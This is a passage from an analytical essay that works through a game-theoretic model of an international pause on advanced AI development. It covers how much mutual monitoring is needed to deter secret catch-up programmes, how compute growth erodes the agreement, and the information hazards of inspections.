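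**m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w**

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m cannot exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to respond, and a 32 percent chance of catching a breach in time is enough to deter one. But the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the same capability gap faster.

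| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Findings per month needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries are willing to pay. Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Various terms and conditions move the date:

- Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents an agreement from starting.
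- If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after a finding, cooperation ends at month 10.9.
- If both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.
- If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

Because compute growth shortens the time to respond to a breach in this model, the agreement could also freeze each country's stock of chips. The time to respond would then stop shrinking. A cap on compute would therefore be more useful as part of a joint pause than alone, because it would preserve each side's ability to respond to a breach.

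An agreement is harder between countries with similar amounts of compute. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, no agreement could start. A state that expects its lead in compute to shrink therefore has a reason to negotiate early.

The dates deserve little weight, since Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the calibration, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still finish first, so a secret advance might gain the follower less than the payoffs imply. Under the takeoff scenario's own risks, the leader would initially find it too dangerous to respond to a breach by resuming the race, and cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1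 to month 10.4.

The model leaves out a further drawback of monitoring. Inspections can reveal secrets that matter for defence, as well as how close the race is. The preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead when they learn they are close. Openness still tends to be safer overall, except when a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting whether each side has kept to the limit, but not how capable its systems are.
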